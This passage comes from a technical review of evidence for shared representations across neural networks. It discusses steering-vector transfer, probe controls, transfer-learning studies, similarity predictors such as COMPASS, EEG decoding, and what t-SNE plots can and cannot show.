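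The strength of the steering probably explains much of this. In Qwen, one of the four models, random vectors of the same length as Qwen's own vector changed at most 2 answers, while random vectors of the same length as the one carried from Gemma changed at least 22. The target and the starting behaviour were the same in both tests, so the carried vector probably steered much more strongly, and strong enough steering in almost any direction can suppress a behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every vector the same length and setting the strength from the target's own tool.

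Syed's maps may also have been poor, since the experiments used the same 115 prompts to fit the maps and to score the steering, so the results don't show that the four models encode misalignment differently. The steering effect would have been much the same without any correspondence between the models, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1. The carried directions worked better as probes. In eleven of the twelve cases they distinguished the target's fine-tuned activations from its original ones with 72–93% accuracy, although three of the twelve estimates had intervals wide enough to include chance.

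### Information that the target may not use

Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to a second model to predict that model's success. Accuracy averaged 66% across 14 models and 800 reasoning problems. Shuffling the labels gave 55%, but always predicting the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the probe beat the stronger baseline by about 3 percentage points.

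They next removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness and checked whether the models' answers changed. On the few problems that every model had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed. On a larger set of 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness that has little influence on their answers.

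The experiment better supports a weaker conclusion, that a probe's transfer between models doesn't establish a shared mechanism. The shared information may be how hard a question is, which both models could represent without using it to choose an answer. The models might also have compensated for the missing part by using other directions. This probe differs from the correctness direction of Armstrong and colleagues, which compares candidate answers to the same question and so can't succeed by detecting hard questions. Whether the target model uses their correctness direction when it answers remains untested.

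### Held-out words and shuffled rotations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* computes a direction for every word in a shared vocabulary. At a given layer, this is the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text. The study averages the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to the given layer's activations, which produces a matrix J. If u is the vector of output weights for a word, the word's direction is J′u.

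The study fits a rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words and tests it on 300 others that share no word stem with them. A rotation has much less freedom than a general linear map. Besides checking whether a transferred vector makes the target word more probable, the study compares the vector's whole pattern of side effects on 2,499 other words with that of the receiving model's own vector. For example, steering towards "violin" should raise the probability of "orchestra" more than that of "tractor".

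Across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, these patterns had a rank correlation of 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high. A rotation fitted after shuffling the word pairs scored zero or below. This is an especially good control because it uses the same fitting procedure and the same vectors, and removes only the correspondence between words.

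The study also compares the models without using a map between them. It builds a table of cosines between the words' directions for each model, then compares the tables using a version of CKA. Agreement in late layers was 0.78, against 0.002 with shuffled words. But the output weights alone gave 0.64, and directions computed with randomised middle layers gave 0.57, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on what the middle layers have learned. The clearest evidence about the middle layers comes from earlier layers, where maps between the words' directions scored 0.85–0.86 on the side-effect test and maps between output weights scored only 0.44–0.48.

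The study also rotated vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The vectors transferred in both directions for every pair of models, and shuffled rotations had almost no effect. But the rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two-thirds of the increase for a class also appeared in closely related classes. These results are good evidence that the models' representations correspond, but only coarsely and partially.

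In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) also measured geometry before testing transfer. They compared tokens' input and output vectors across models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. To compare global geometry, they computed the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them across models. To compare local geometry, they reconstructed each token's vector as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and compared the weights. Both global and local similarity were high in most cases, but global similarity was low among the Gemma 2 models.

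Lee and colleagues then fitted a least-squares map on output vectors alone and used it to carry steering vectors taken from hidden layers. Although the map was fitted without using the hidden layers or the behaviours being steered, the carried vectors usually had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors, for example in reducing toxic text from GPT-2. They report no random-direction control for steering, and models in one family may share much of their training data. They tested steering only in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, where the geometry mostly matched. Carrying vectors between the Gemma 2 models would have been more informative, because success there would have shown that transfer doesn't require similar geometry.

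### What makes a transfer result evidence of correspondence

Different design features rule out different explanations of a successful transfer.

| Design feature | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Fitting the map without labels | Training rewarded the map for performing the task |
| Testing concepts that were absent from the fitting data | The map learned a pairing for those particular concepts |
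| A random direction in the target, at the same strength | Any push of that size changes the behaviour |
| A direction orthogonal to the tested one | The control worked only because it resembled the tested direction |
| A random source direction sent through the map | The map turns any input into an effective direction |
| A map fitted on shuffled pairs | The fitting procedure works without a real correspondence |

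Random and orthogonal directions are similar controls, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, which makes it almost orthogonal. Both are fairly weak controls, since they may point where the model's activations hardly vary. A random direction sent through the map is a harder test, and a shuffled map is harder still. Unlike these controls, the side-effect test in the Jacobian-space study can show whether the carried vector acts like the right concept or just like some concept.

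If the fitting data contain nothing like the concept being tested, transfer may fail for lack of data, but if they contain many examples of it, the map may link a cue in one model to a different cue in the other. The Jacobian-space study avoids both problems by withholding some words from a large set of similar ones and fitting the map on the rest. Researchers who study a single concept could do something similar by fitting the map on many other concepts.

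Researchers still lack a set of language models known to encode a concept differently, which would give a direct estimate of how often transfer succeeds without shared representations. The ARC results provide a rough substitute. In the two smallest models, the correctness direction was of little or no use. It lowered one model's accuracy from 37% to 34% and raised the other's from 45% to 49%. When Armstrong and colleagues carried these directions through maps fitted with relevant texts, recovery ranged from −25% to 89%, depending on the target. Directions from every larger model recovered at least 86%. A poor source usually reduces transfer, as it should if transfer depends on the source. But a direction that barely worked in its own model sometimes did nearly as well as the target's own, which suggests that the map and the target can produce much of the success on their own.

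## Downstream accuracy compared across many model pairs

In the simplest form of transfer, researchers apply a model to a new task by fine-tuning it or training a probe on its activations. They often treat a good score as a sign that the model reused its old features, or good scores from two models as a sign that both represent the inputs similarly.

A gain in accuracy can have other causes:

- Pretrained weights may have a better scale than random ones, whatever features they encode.
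- The old and new images may share low-level statistics, such as how often each pixel value occurs.
- The new task may be so easy that the starting point hardly matters.
- A flexible classifier on top may learn the task by itself.

### Gains without reused features

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found that copying almost any number of layers from another network could improve accuracy, even after fine-tuning. Later experiments tested how much of such improvements comes from the copied features.

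In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease from about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. With this much data, pretraining on ImageNet hardly changed the score. ResNet-50 scored 96.7% starting from ImageNet weights and 96.4% starting from random ones, and a network with about a twentieth as many parameters scored 95.8% from either start.

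Pretraining mattered more with 10,000 photographs, where it raised ResNet-50's score from 93.3% to 94.8%. Raghu and colleagues then drew new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which keeps their scale but destroys their features. This network scored 94.4%, so scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. With 100,000 photographs, networks trained from the three sets of starting weights scored within 0.2 points of each other.

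They also compared the networks' representations using CCA. For the large architectures, a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one were less similar after training than two randomly initialized ones, despite nearly equal accuracy. ResNet-50's lowest layer also changed little during training, even when it was randomly initialized. High similarity before and after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model reused anything useful. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) uses CKA between pretrained and fine-tuned features to assess transferability in medical scans, and measures segmentation accuracy separately. A high CKA is evidence of reuse only if it exceeds the CKA between a randomly initialized network's features before and after training.

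By that standard, Raghu and colleagues found feature reuse mostly in the network's lowest two stages. Even there, the useful features were generic, because filling the first layer with Gabor filters (stripe detectors computed from a formula) worked as well as copying the pretrained first layer.

The retina results don't hold for every medical task. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), weight statistics explain most of the benefit of transfer when that benefit is small, but less than half of it when transfer works well, which is also when the evidence for feature reuse is strongest.

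Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested feature reuse by cutting the new task's images into square blocks and shuffling them to destroy their visual features. They used progressively smaller blocks until only the set of pixel values remained. If pretraining helps by supplying features such as edges and shapes, its advantage should shrink as the blocks do. This happened for photographs and clip art. The relative advantage did not decline in this way for quick line drawings, which look least like ImageNet photographs, so something other than visual features was helping. Pretrained networks also trained at a fairly stable speed at every block size, while randomly initialized ones slowed drastically as the blocks shrank.

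On chest X-rays, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had a CKA between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer. A fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch had a CKA of at most 0.08, although both were accurate. I would trust the ordering more than the values, because two networks trained from scratch scored at most 0.04 with each other, which is unusually low. In *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, Yellapragada (2020) found 0.77 to 0.82 between networks trained from different random weights on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

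The two fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes, and averaging their weights generally did not reduce accuracy. They resembled each other because they started from the same model. Successful transfer between two such models is therefore weak evidence about independently trained models.

Fine-tuning can also create the features that a later test finds. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) followed a network trained on ImageNet as it learned to classify celebrity faces. Characteristic face features appeared after 100 to 600 new images. The higher layers had rarely contained anything very similar before, though some face detectors in the middle layers developed from ImageNet detectors. Accuracy after fine-tuning therefore partly measures how quickly a model learns.

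### Control tasks for probes

Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but the probe can still learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. For a task such as naming parts of speech, they give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

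Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 6 points. The larger probe is more accurate on parts of speech but gives weaker evidence about the representation, because it could have done nearly as well by memorising.

A control task tests one probe on one model, so even high selectivity in two models doesn't show that they represent the inputs alike.

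### Predicting transfer from similarity

Some researchers measure the similarity of many pairs of models, then carry out the transfer for each pair and check whether more similar pairs transfer better. This test works only if similarity is measured separately from transfer success, because if transfer success were itself the similarity score, the correlation would be 1 by definition and would provide no evidence about the models.

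The largest such study here is by Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, who wanted to predict which models are worth combining. They tested two kinds of combination:

- **Alignment.** They joined a frozen image model to a frozen text model through a pair of linear projections fitted on captioned photographs. The score was how often the combined system ranked the right caption first for a new image. They tested 72 pairs, drawn from 19 image models and 10 text models.
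- **Merging.** They fine-tuned 14 image models on eight tasks each, then averaged the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same model. The score was the share of the original accuracy that survived on the two tasks. This gave 28 merges per model and 392 in all.

Gröger and colleagues' predictor, COMPASS, is the product of two numbers, ease and ceiling. Ease is the pair's mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, corrected for chance. Ceiling depends on the application. For alignment, it is the image model's average overlap with all the text models in a reference library. For merging, it is 1 minus the original model's average overlap with other image models, so the score is higher for models unlike the rest. They argue that these specialised models change less, and more consistently, during fine-tuning.

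The table gives the Pearson correlation of each predictor with success. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in success that a straight-line prediction explains. The alignment figures are for Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

| Predictor | Alignment: correlation | Alignment: unexplained | Merging: correlation | Merging: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 0.90 | 19% | 0.70 | 51% |
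| Ease alone | 0.84 | 29% | 0.67 | 55% |
| Ceiling alone | 0.85 | 28% | 0.64 | 59% |
| Linear CKA | 0.63 | 60% | 0.25 | 94% |

On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, COMPASS reached 0.91 and CKA 0.68, which leaves 17% and 54% unexplained.

In an appendix, Gröger and colleagues recomputed all the measures with identical inputs, probe images and layer search, so that only the formula differed. CKA's correlation with the same Flickr30k results was then only 0.34, against 0.82 for neighbour overlap. They don't say which change lowered CKA's figure. The appendix's use of rank correlations can't explain the drop, because CKA's rank correlation in the main set-up is also 0.63. The choice of layers is one possible cause, since a search that favours layers with high neighbour overlap would put CKA at a disadvantage.

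Layer choice also affects the outcome. Before fitting each alignment, Gröger and colleagues picked the two layers with the highest neighbour overlap on a sample of captioned photographs. The measurements of overlap and transfer performance therefore weren't fully separate, which may favour overlap as a predictor.

The advantage of overlap over CKA also depends on the fitting method. When the alignment was repeated on 24 of the pairs with three kinds of trained adapter, CKA's rank correlations with success were 0.79, 0.60 and 0.78, and those of ease were 0.78, 0.56 and 0.78. COMPASS still correlated more strongly with success than CKA did for all three adapters because of the alignment ceiling, which by itself reached 0.97 for the linear adapter. The ceiling is a property of the image model, so it is the same for every pair containing that model. Much of the predictive power therefore comes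 from how well an image model suits text models in general, rather than how well the two models in a pair agree.

The choice of probe images also matters for merging. The ease figure of 0.67 comes from images of handwritten digits. With a mixture of images from all eight tasks, the ease figure fell to 0.42, and COMPASS reached 0.65, barely better than the ceiling's 0.64.

Gröger and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of ease, but it adds little to the evidence from the correlations. It gives a lower bound on the probability that training brings two models' neighbourhoods close together, and the bound rises with their initial overlap. But the theorem assumes that training shrinks the expected gap between the models in proportion to its initial size, which is most of what needs proving. It also doesn't apply to the main alignment experiments, which fitted the projections with a formula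 instead of training them in steps.

### From many pairs to one

A correlation of 0.70 does little to narrow down the result for a single pair. The typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. For merging, this factor is 71% with COMPASS and 97% with CKA.

The argument from transfer runs the other way, from success to similarity, and a correlation can be turned into the likelihood ratio it needs. Call a pair similar if its similarity score is above the median, and call a transfer successful if its result is above the median. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the proportion of similar pairs that succeed is

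1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

and the proportion of dissimilar pairs that succeed is 1 minus this. For ease in the alignment experiments, the proportions are 82% and 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. For CKA, they are 72% and 28%, a ratio of about 2.5. For CKA in merging, they are 58% and 42%, a ratio of about 1.4. One success is therefore moderate evidence of similarity at best, and in the last case almost none.

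Even these ratios apply only to a pair drawn at random from a similar pool. Among merges of a single original model, the rank correlation between COMPASS and success had a median of only 0.28 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.75. The pooled figure is much higher because 74% of the variation in merging success is between the original models, so someone comparing two merges of the same model can't rely on that figure. The within-group correlation was higher for alignment. Among pairs whose image models came from the same family, ease had a median rank correlation of 0.80 with success, although it was 0.43 for classification models.

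The pools also contain fewer independent cases than the totals suggest, because each model appears in many pairs. Gröger and colleagues fitted a regression that used only model size and labels such as model family and training method. Its predictions of alignment success had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual results when the test pairs came from families it had been fitted on, and 0.60 when a whole family was left out of the fitting. Training method could therefore influence both similarity and success without one causing the other. Fine-tuning three CLIP image models (trained to match images with captions) for ordinary classification was the closest thing to an intervention. It lowered both the ceiling and the alignment score for all three, but fine-tuning also changes much else about a model.

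"Similar" here also means similar relative to the other models in the pool. The CLIP models had the highest average overlap with text models, but this was only 0.14, where 1 means identical neighbours. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, likewise found little local agreement among 16 language models. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs and about 0.10 for only the closest neighbours. Part of the drop may be because close pairs have similar distances, so small disagreements easily reorder them.

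This is consistent with COMPASS, because a measure with a low average can still predict which pairs will do best if it tends to be higher for pairs that transfer better. But it means that a pair can rank near the top for transfer even when the two models disagree about most inputs' neighbours.

### Similar representations with different outputs

Other studies compare representational similarity with agreement between outputs, without transferring anything. Yellapragada trained image classifiers with seven architectures on CIFAR-100 and compared the CKA of each pair with the divergence between their output probabilities. The correlation was −0.75, so more similar networks tended to give more similar outputs, but CKA left 44% of the variation in divergence unexplained. Many pairs had the same CKA but different divergences, or the same divergence but different CKAs. For small networks that learned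 to navigate a grid, the average correlation was −0.72.

Yellapragada also built a pair of networks with a CKA of 0.99 but opposite outputs. Both networks used the same frozen layers to tell cats from dogs, but Yellapragada trained one final layer on correct labels and the other on swapped labels, using different units for each. A new classifier would work equally well on either network's frozen features, so the pair doesn't contradict the claim that similarity predicts transfer.

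*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* compares models of different sizes and starting weights trained on an artificial language with nested structure. Models with similar representations didn't always make similar predictions on new kinds of sentences, and the result depended on which representations the researchers compared.

Representations can also change during a single language model's fine-tuning without a matching change in measured behaviour. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed the shape of the cloud of activations in four models during fine-tuning. In three of them, the shape changed substantially while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 2–3%. Next-word probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, did change, so the mismatch is partly due to the crudeness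 of refusal rate as a measure. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

The similarity measure can also be too crude. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured a cosine similarity above 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning. It then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.557. A large component common to all activations can keep the raw cosine high while smaller differences determine which features are active. But the dictionary came from the model before fine-tuning, so some of the fall may reflect a poor fit to the new activations.

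*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how easily the answer can be recovered from a layer separately from how far the layer's geometry has moved. Reading a layer through the model's output head shows only how recoverable the answer is, so the study also computes CKA between the original and fine-tuned models. By that measure, the later layers change most.

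Similar answers and similar representations sometimes occur together. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared languages within two Qwen3 models. When a model answered multiple-choice questions more consistently across two languages, it also tended to represent translations of the same sentence in those languages more similarly, after subtracting the baseline similarity of unrelated sentences. The study covers only some layers and doesn't show that either kind of similarity causes the other.

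### Transfer between brains

In one study of brain recordings, both transfer accuracy and geometric similarity were at chance. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, trained a decoder on one person's recordings to identify the word or phrase the person was imagining, then tested it on another person. They did this for 482 ordered pairs of people in three datasets. Average accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of chance in every dataset, and no pair's accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They also compared the geometry of people's recordings without a decoder, by correlating tables of distances between words. The average correlations were 0.04, −0.03 and 0.02, no higher than with shuffled labels.

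Adeika and Osuagwu warn that if a decoder barely works on the person it was trained on, its failure on another person can't show that the two share nothing. In two datasets, decoders beat chance by only 1 and 5 points on the people they were trained on, so there was little to transfer. In the third, they beat it by 13 points and still failed on other people, which is much better evidence against shared representations. But those decoders may have been reading muscle activity rather than imagined speech.

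One decoder in the study, trained to tell imagined speech from rest, did transfer to new people, with about 61% accuracy. But it labelled recordings as imagined speech more often when they came from the interval just before imagining began (66%) than when they came from the imagining itself (61%). The people shared some response to the preceding prompt, and without recordings from that interval, the result would have looked like a shared signature of imagined speech.

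## What t-SNE plots can and cannot show

A transfer score reduces the comparison of two models to one number. For more detail, researchers can plot each input's activations as a dot and look at how the dots group together. They first have to reduce the activations to two dimensions, often with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. UMAP, a related method, dates from 2018. PCA (principal component analysis) is much older and plots the points along the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

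### How t-SNE draws a picture

t-SNE begins by converting distances into neighbour probabilities. For inputs i and j with activation vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the probability of j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over every input except i. A small σᵢ concentrates the probability on the nearest few inputs, and a large one spreads it out. The user controls this by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, in bits. The algorithm finds the σᵢ that gives each input the chosen perplexity.

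For example, suppose three inputs are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a given input, and 2σᵢ² is 4. Their probabilities are 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. The perplexity is 2.4 rather than 3, because the furthest input has such a low probability.

The algorithm then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results to add up to 1 over all pairs, which gives a set of probabilities P. Next it places the inputs in the plane at positions yᵢ and computes a second set, Q, in which a pair's probability is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). This curve has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. At distance 5 it has fallen to 1/26 of its peak, while a bell curve with a σ of 1 has fallen to about 1/270,000. Moderately similar inputs can therefore sit far apart without a large penalty, which compensates for the lack of room in a plane.

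Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all pairs. Drawing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence much more than drawing distant inputs close together. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, describe each move as the sum of an attraction and a repulsion between points. Programs usually multiply the attraction by a constant such as 12 in the first steps, which is called early exaggeration. The points settle at a local minimum, so the final picture can depend on where they started.

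### Which features carry meaning

A point's close neighbours are usually the most trustworthy part of a t-SNE plot, followed by the grouping of points into clusters. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier evaluations and rated both methods as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging how dense a cluster is or how far apart points, clusters or classes are.

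t-SNE plots don't preserve differences in density because the algorithm adjusts σ, the width of each point's neighbourhood, to the spacing of nearby points. If points are typically 1 apart in one cluster and 10 apart in another, the algorithm gives points in the second cluster a σ ten times as large. The neighbour probabilities in the two clusters are then the same, so the plot shows the clusters as about equally dense.

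Gaps between clusters lose their meaning for a similar reason. At a distance of 10σ the exponential is about e⁻⁵⁰, and at 20σ about e⁻²⁰⁰. Both are effectively zero, so doubling the gap has almost no effect on P. The axes have no meaning either, because rotating or reflecting the picture leaves Q unchanged. *All the single cells*, a 2024 guide for biologists, warns that repeated runs of t-SNE or UMAP give different coordinates.

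### Identical pictures of different data

t-SNE plots are also an unreliable guide to how strongly the data are clustered. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same t-SNE plots.

Their construction adds the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of points. In the example above, adding 100 changes the three distances from 1, 2 and 3 to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. Every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the neighbour probabilities stay at 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08 and t-SNE solves the same optimisation problem. Points with the new distances always exist, although n points may need n − 1 dimensions.

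Bergam and colleagues measure cluster strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that are barely separate. The authors prove that for any clustered dataset and any chosen fraction, there is an "impostor" dataset with the same t-SNE plots whose score is that fraction of the original's.

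Suppose 200 points form two equal clusters, with a distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 10 between points in different clusters, so the silhouette score is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5 and lowers the score to 0.005. t-SNE can't distinguish the new points from the originals, although linear CKA between the two sets is only 0.14.

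They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart, and the order of each cell's neighbours was the same in both datasets, but the tables of distances had much weaker clusters in the impostor. Two datasets can therefore have nearly identical t-SNE plots and the same order of neighbours even when their distances differ greatly.

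t-SNE can also draw very different plots of two datasets whose distances are almost identical, as Bergam and colleagues proved. They took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. The plots varied greatly depending on the changes, but linear CKA between any two of these datasets must be at least 0.98 because the changes are so small relative to the distances.

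### Hidden clusters and outliers

A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though PCA still showed them.

This happens because points in many dimensions can be closer to the centre than to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are typically about 63 apart, while each is about 45 from the cluster's centre. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them together. Adding 220 such points to a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by the language model RoBERTa, could halve the plot's silhouette score.

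t-SNE also pulls outliers toward the other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that for large datasets, no finished t-SNE plot can show a value much above 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the input. In practice, the plotted value rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

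This seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues' favourable rating for outliers, which relies partly on a user study where people found outliers more easily with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The two results may concern different things, since a plot can show that a point doesn't belong to any cluster without showing how far away it is. The fraud example is more worrying, though, because many of the outliers weren't visible at all. Anyone comparing how two models represent an unusual input should measure its distance from other inputs directly.

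Li and Mossel found a more basic problem with what t-SNE optimises. If more than three inputs are all equally far apart, the best possible plot puts them all at a single point. Equal distances make all the probabilities in P equal, so the best plot makes all the probabilities in Q equal too. That requires the plotted points to be equally far apart, and at most three distinct points in a plane can be.

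They proved a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant. As the number of points and dimensions grows, almost all of the points in the best possible plot fall within a tiny circle. The proof uses the same σ for every point and is about the best possible plot, whereas a program stops at a local minimum. In their numerical examples of a sphere split into two caps, the points mostly crowded together, but magnifying the plot revealed the two groups. Plotting software normally scales the axes to fit the points, so a reader wouldn't notice the crowding.

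Even points that are close together in a plot may not have been close in the original data. Li and Mossel show that, for random points on such a sphere, every map into a plane, including t-SNE, puts almost every point very near another that was originally well away from it.

### What the plots get right

These results limit what a reader can infer from a plot alone, but they don't show that most plots are wrong. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration and proved that it contracts well-separated clusters in the data into tight clusters in the plot. Their proof uses much stronger exaggeration than t-SNE programs do, and Li and Mossel note that the paper gives only an informal argument that the clusters in the plot are separate from each other. Arora, Hu and Kothari later proved separation under similar settings.

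The invariance that makes the impostors possible can also be useful. If a layer gains many units of independent random noise, every squared distance rises by about the same amount, so the t-SNE plot hardly changes. Bergam and colleagues plotted two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more nearly equal, but the plots still showed two groups. The plots exaggerated the clusters, but a researcher who only wanted to know whether the groups existed would have got the right answer.

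Dmitry Kobak, Philipp Berens and colleagues have prominently defended these methods. As Jeon and colleagues report, Kobak and Linderman found that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful the plot is, and recommended starting from PCA. Kobak and Berens recommended a high learning rate and similarities computed over a range of scales. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue that two-dimensional plots of single-cell data "do make sense", although Jeon and colleagues also cite that paper as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP represent global structure poorly. Both claims can be true if the useful information is mainly in local groupings.

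Better starting positions can't remove the impostor problem, because it comes from the formula for P. Using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different cluster strengths. UMAP also lacks the exact invariance, but its plots of the original blood-cell data and the impostor looked much alike, apart from the positions of the clusters.

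How much this exaggeration matters for neural networks depends on the geometry of their activations. It is greatest when the inputs to t-SNE are nearly equidistant, which researchers can check by comparing the largest and smallest distances before plotting.

### A separate plot for each model

To support a claim that two models share a representation, researchers may use t-SNE to plot the models separately or together. To plot them separately, they run t-SNE on each model's activations and colour the dots by class. If both plots show ten neat clusters, the models look alike.

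t-SNE lays out each model's activations separately, and the comparison doesn't use the fact that matching rows of the two activation matrices come from the same input. A researcher could show the second model different photographs of the same ten classes and get much the same figure.

Suppose two models each process 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, and separate the classes well. Within each class, one model arranges the photographs by background and the other by lighting, which is unrelated to background. The t-SNE plots of both models will show ten clusters. But a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one model will include, on average, only about one of its ten nearest neighbours in the other. The models share readable information about class but little of how they arrange photographs within each class.

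The colour and digit networks from the stitching experiments could both produce ten tidy clusters when every digit has its own colour. Two models that both separate the classes will almost certainly produce similar plots, whether or not they share anything else, so similar plots are very little evidence of shared representations (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Different plots aren't good evidence of different representations either. Two t-SNE runs on the same activations can put the clusters in different places, and Bergam and colleagues got very different plots from nearly identical sets of almost equidistant points.

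Their blood-cell figure is a useful published example of a side-by-side comparison because the right answer is known. They included it to show that the original and the impostor have different geometries, even though the usual reading of the plots would suggest that they have the same one. The tables of distances are next to the plots.

Researchers more commonly use t-SNE plots to illustrate how a single trained model separates classes. Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE and UMAP can be good at showing how much classes mix, but they cite several studies in which the methods exaggerated the distance between classes. A plot might therefore help reveal that a model confuses two classes, but it can't show that one model separates them more strongly than another.

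### Both models in one plot

A joint plot avoids the problem of unrelated layouts. The researcher fits a map from one model's activations to the other's, pools the mapped activations with the second model's real ones, and runs t-SNE once. Overlap between the two sets of dots suggests that the models share representations, but some of it results from the fitting, which moves the mapped activations towards the real ones.

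When there are more units than photographs, a linear map can turn even random numbers into an exact match for a real model's activations on those photographs. A joint t-SNE plot would then show perfect overlap, although the mapped numbers for new photographs would be unrelated to the model's activations.

Testing on new inputs removes this kind of overfitting, but the overlap can still be misleading. A map that only matches class averages will put the mapped dots for cats among the real dots for cats, even if the two models recognise cats by different cues, as in the coloured-pixel experiment.

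When the fit is poor, a t-SNE plot can also hide a real relation between two models. If a least-squares map explains a fraction R² of the target's variance V, the mapped activations have variance R²V. The average squared distance is then 2R²V between two unrelated mapped activations and (1 − R²)V between a mapped activation and its own target. When R² is below 1/3, a mapped activation is typically closer to an unrelated mapped activation than to its target, so t-SNE may draw the two models as separate clusters.

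Lines between matching inputs make a joint plot more informative because they show whether a photograph's mapped activation landed on its own target or only somewhere in the right class. The researcher can also count how often the nearest real activation belongs to the same input, before t-SNE reduces the activations to two dimensions. This count is better evidence than the overlap in the plot.

### How often researchers over-read the plots

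Jeon and colleagues surveyed visual analytics, a field that builds interactive pictures for exploring data. They found 136 relevant papers published since 2008, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They counted a use as misuse if the method doesn't preserve the kind of structure the paper examined.

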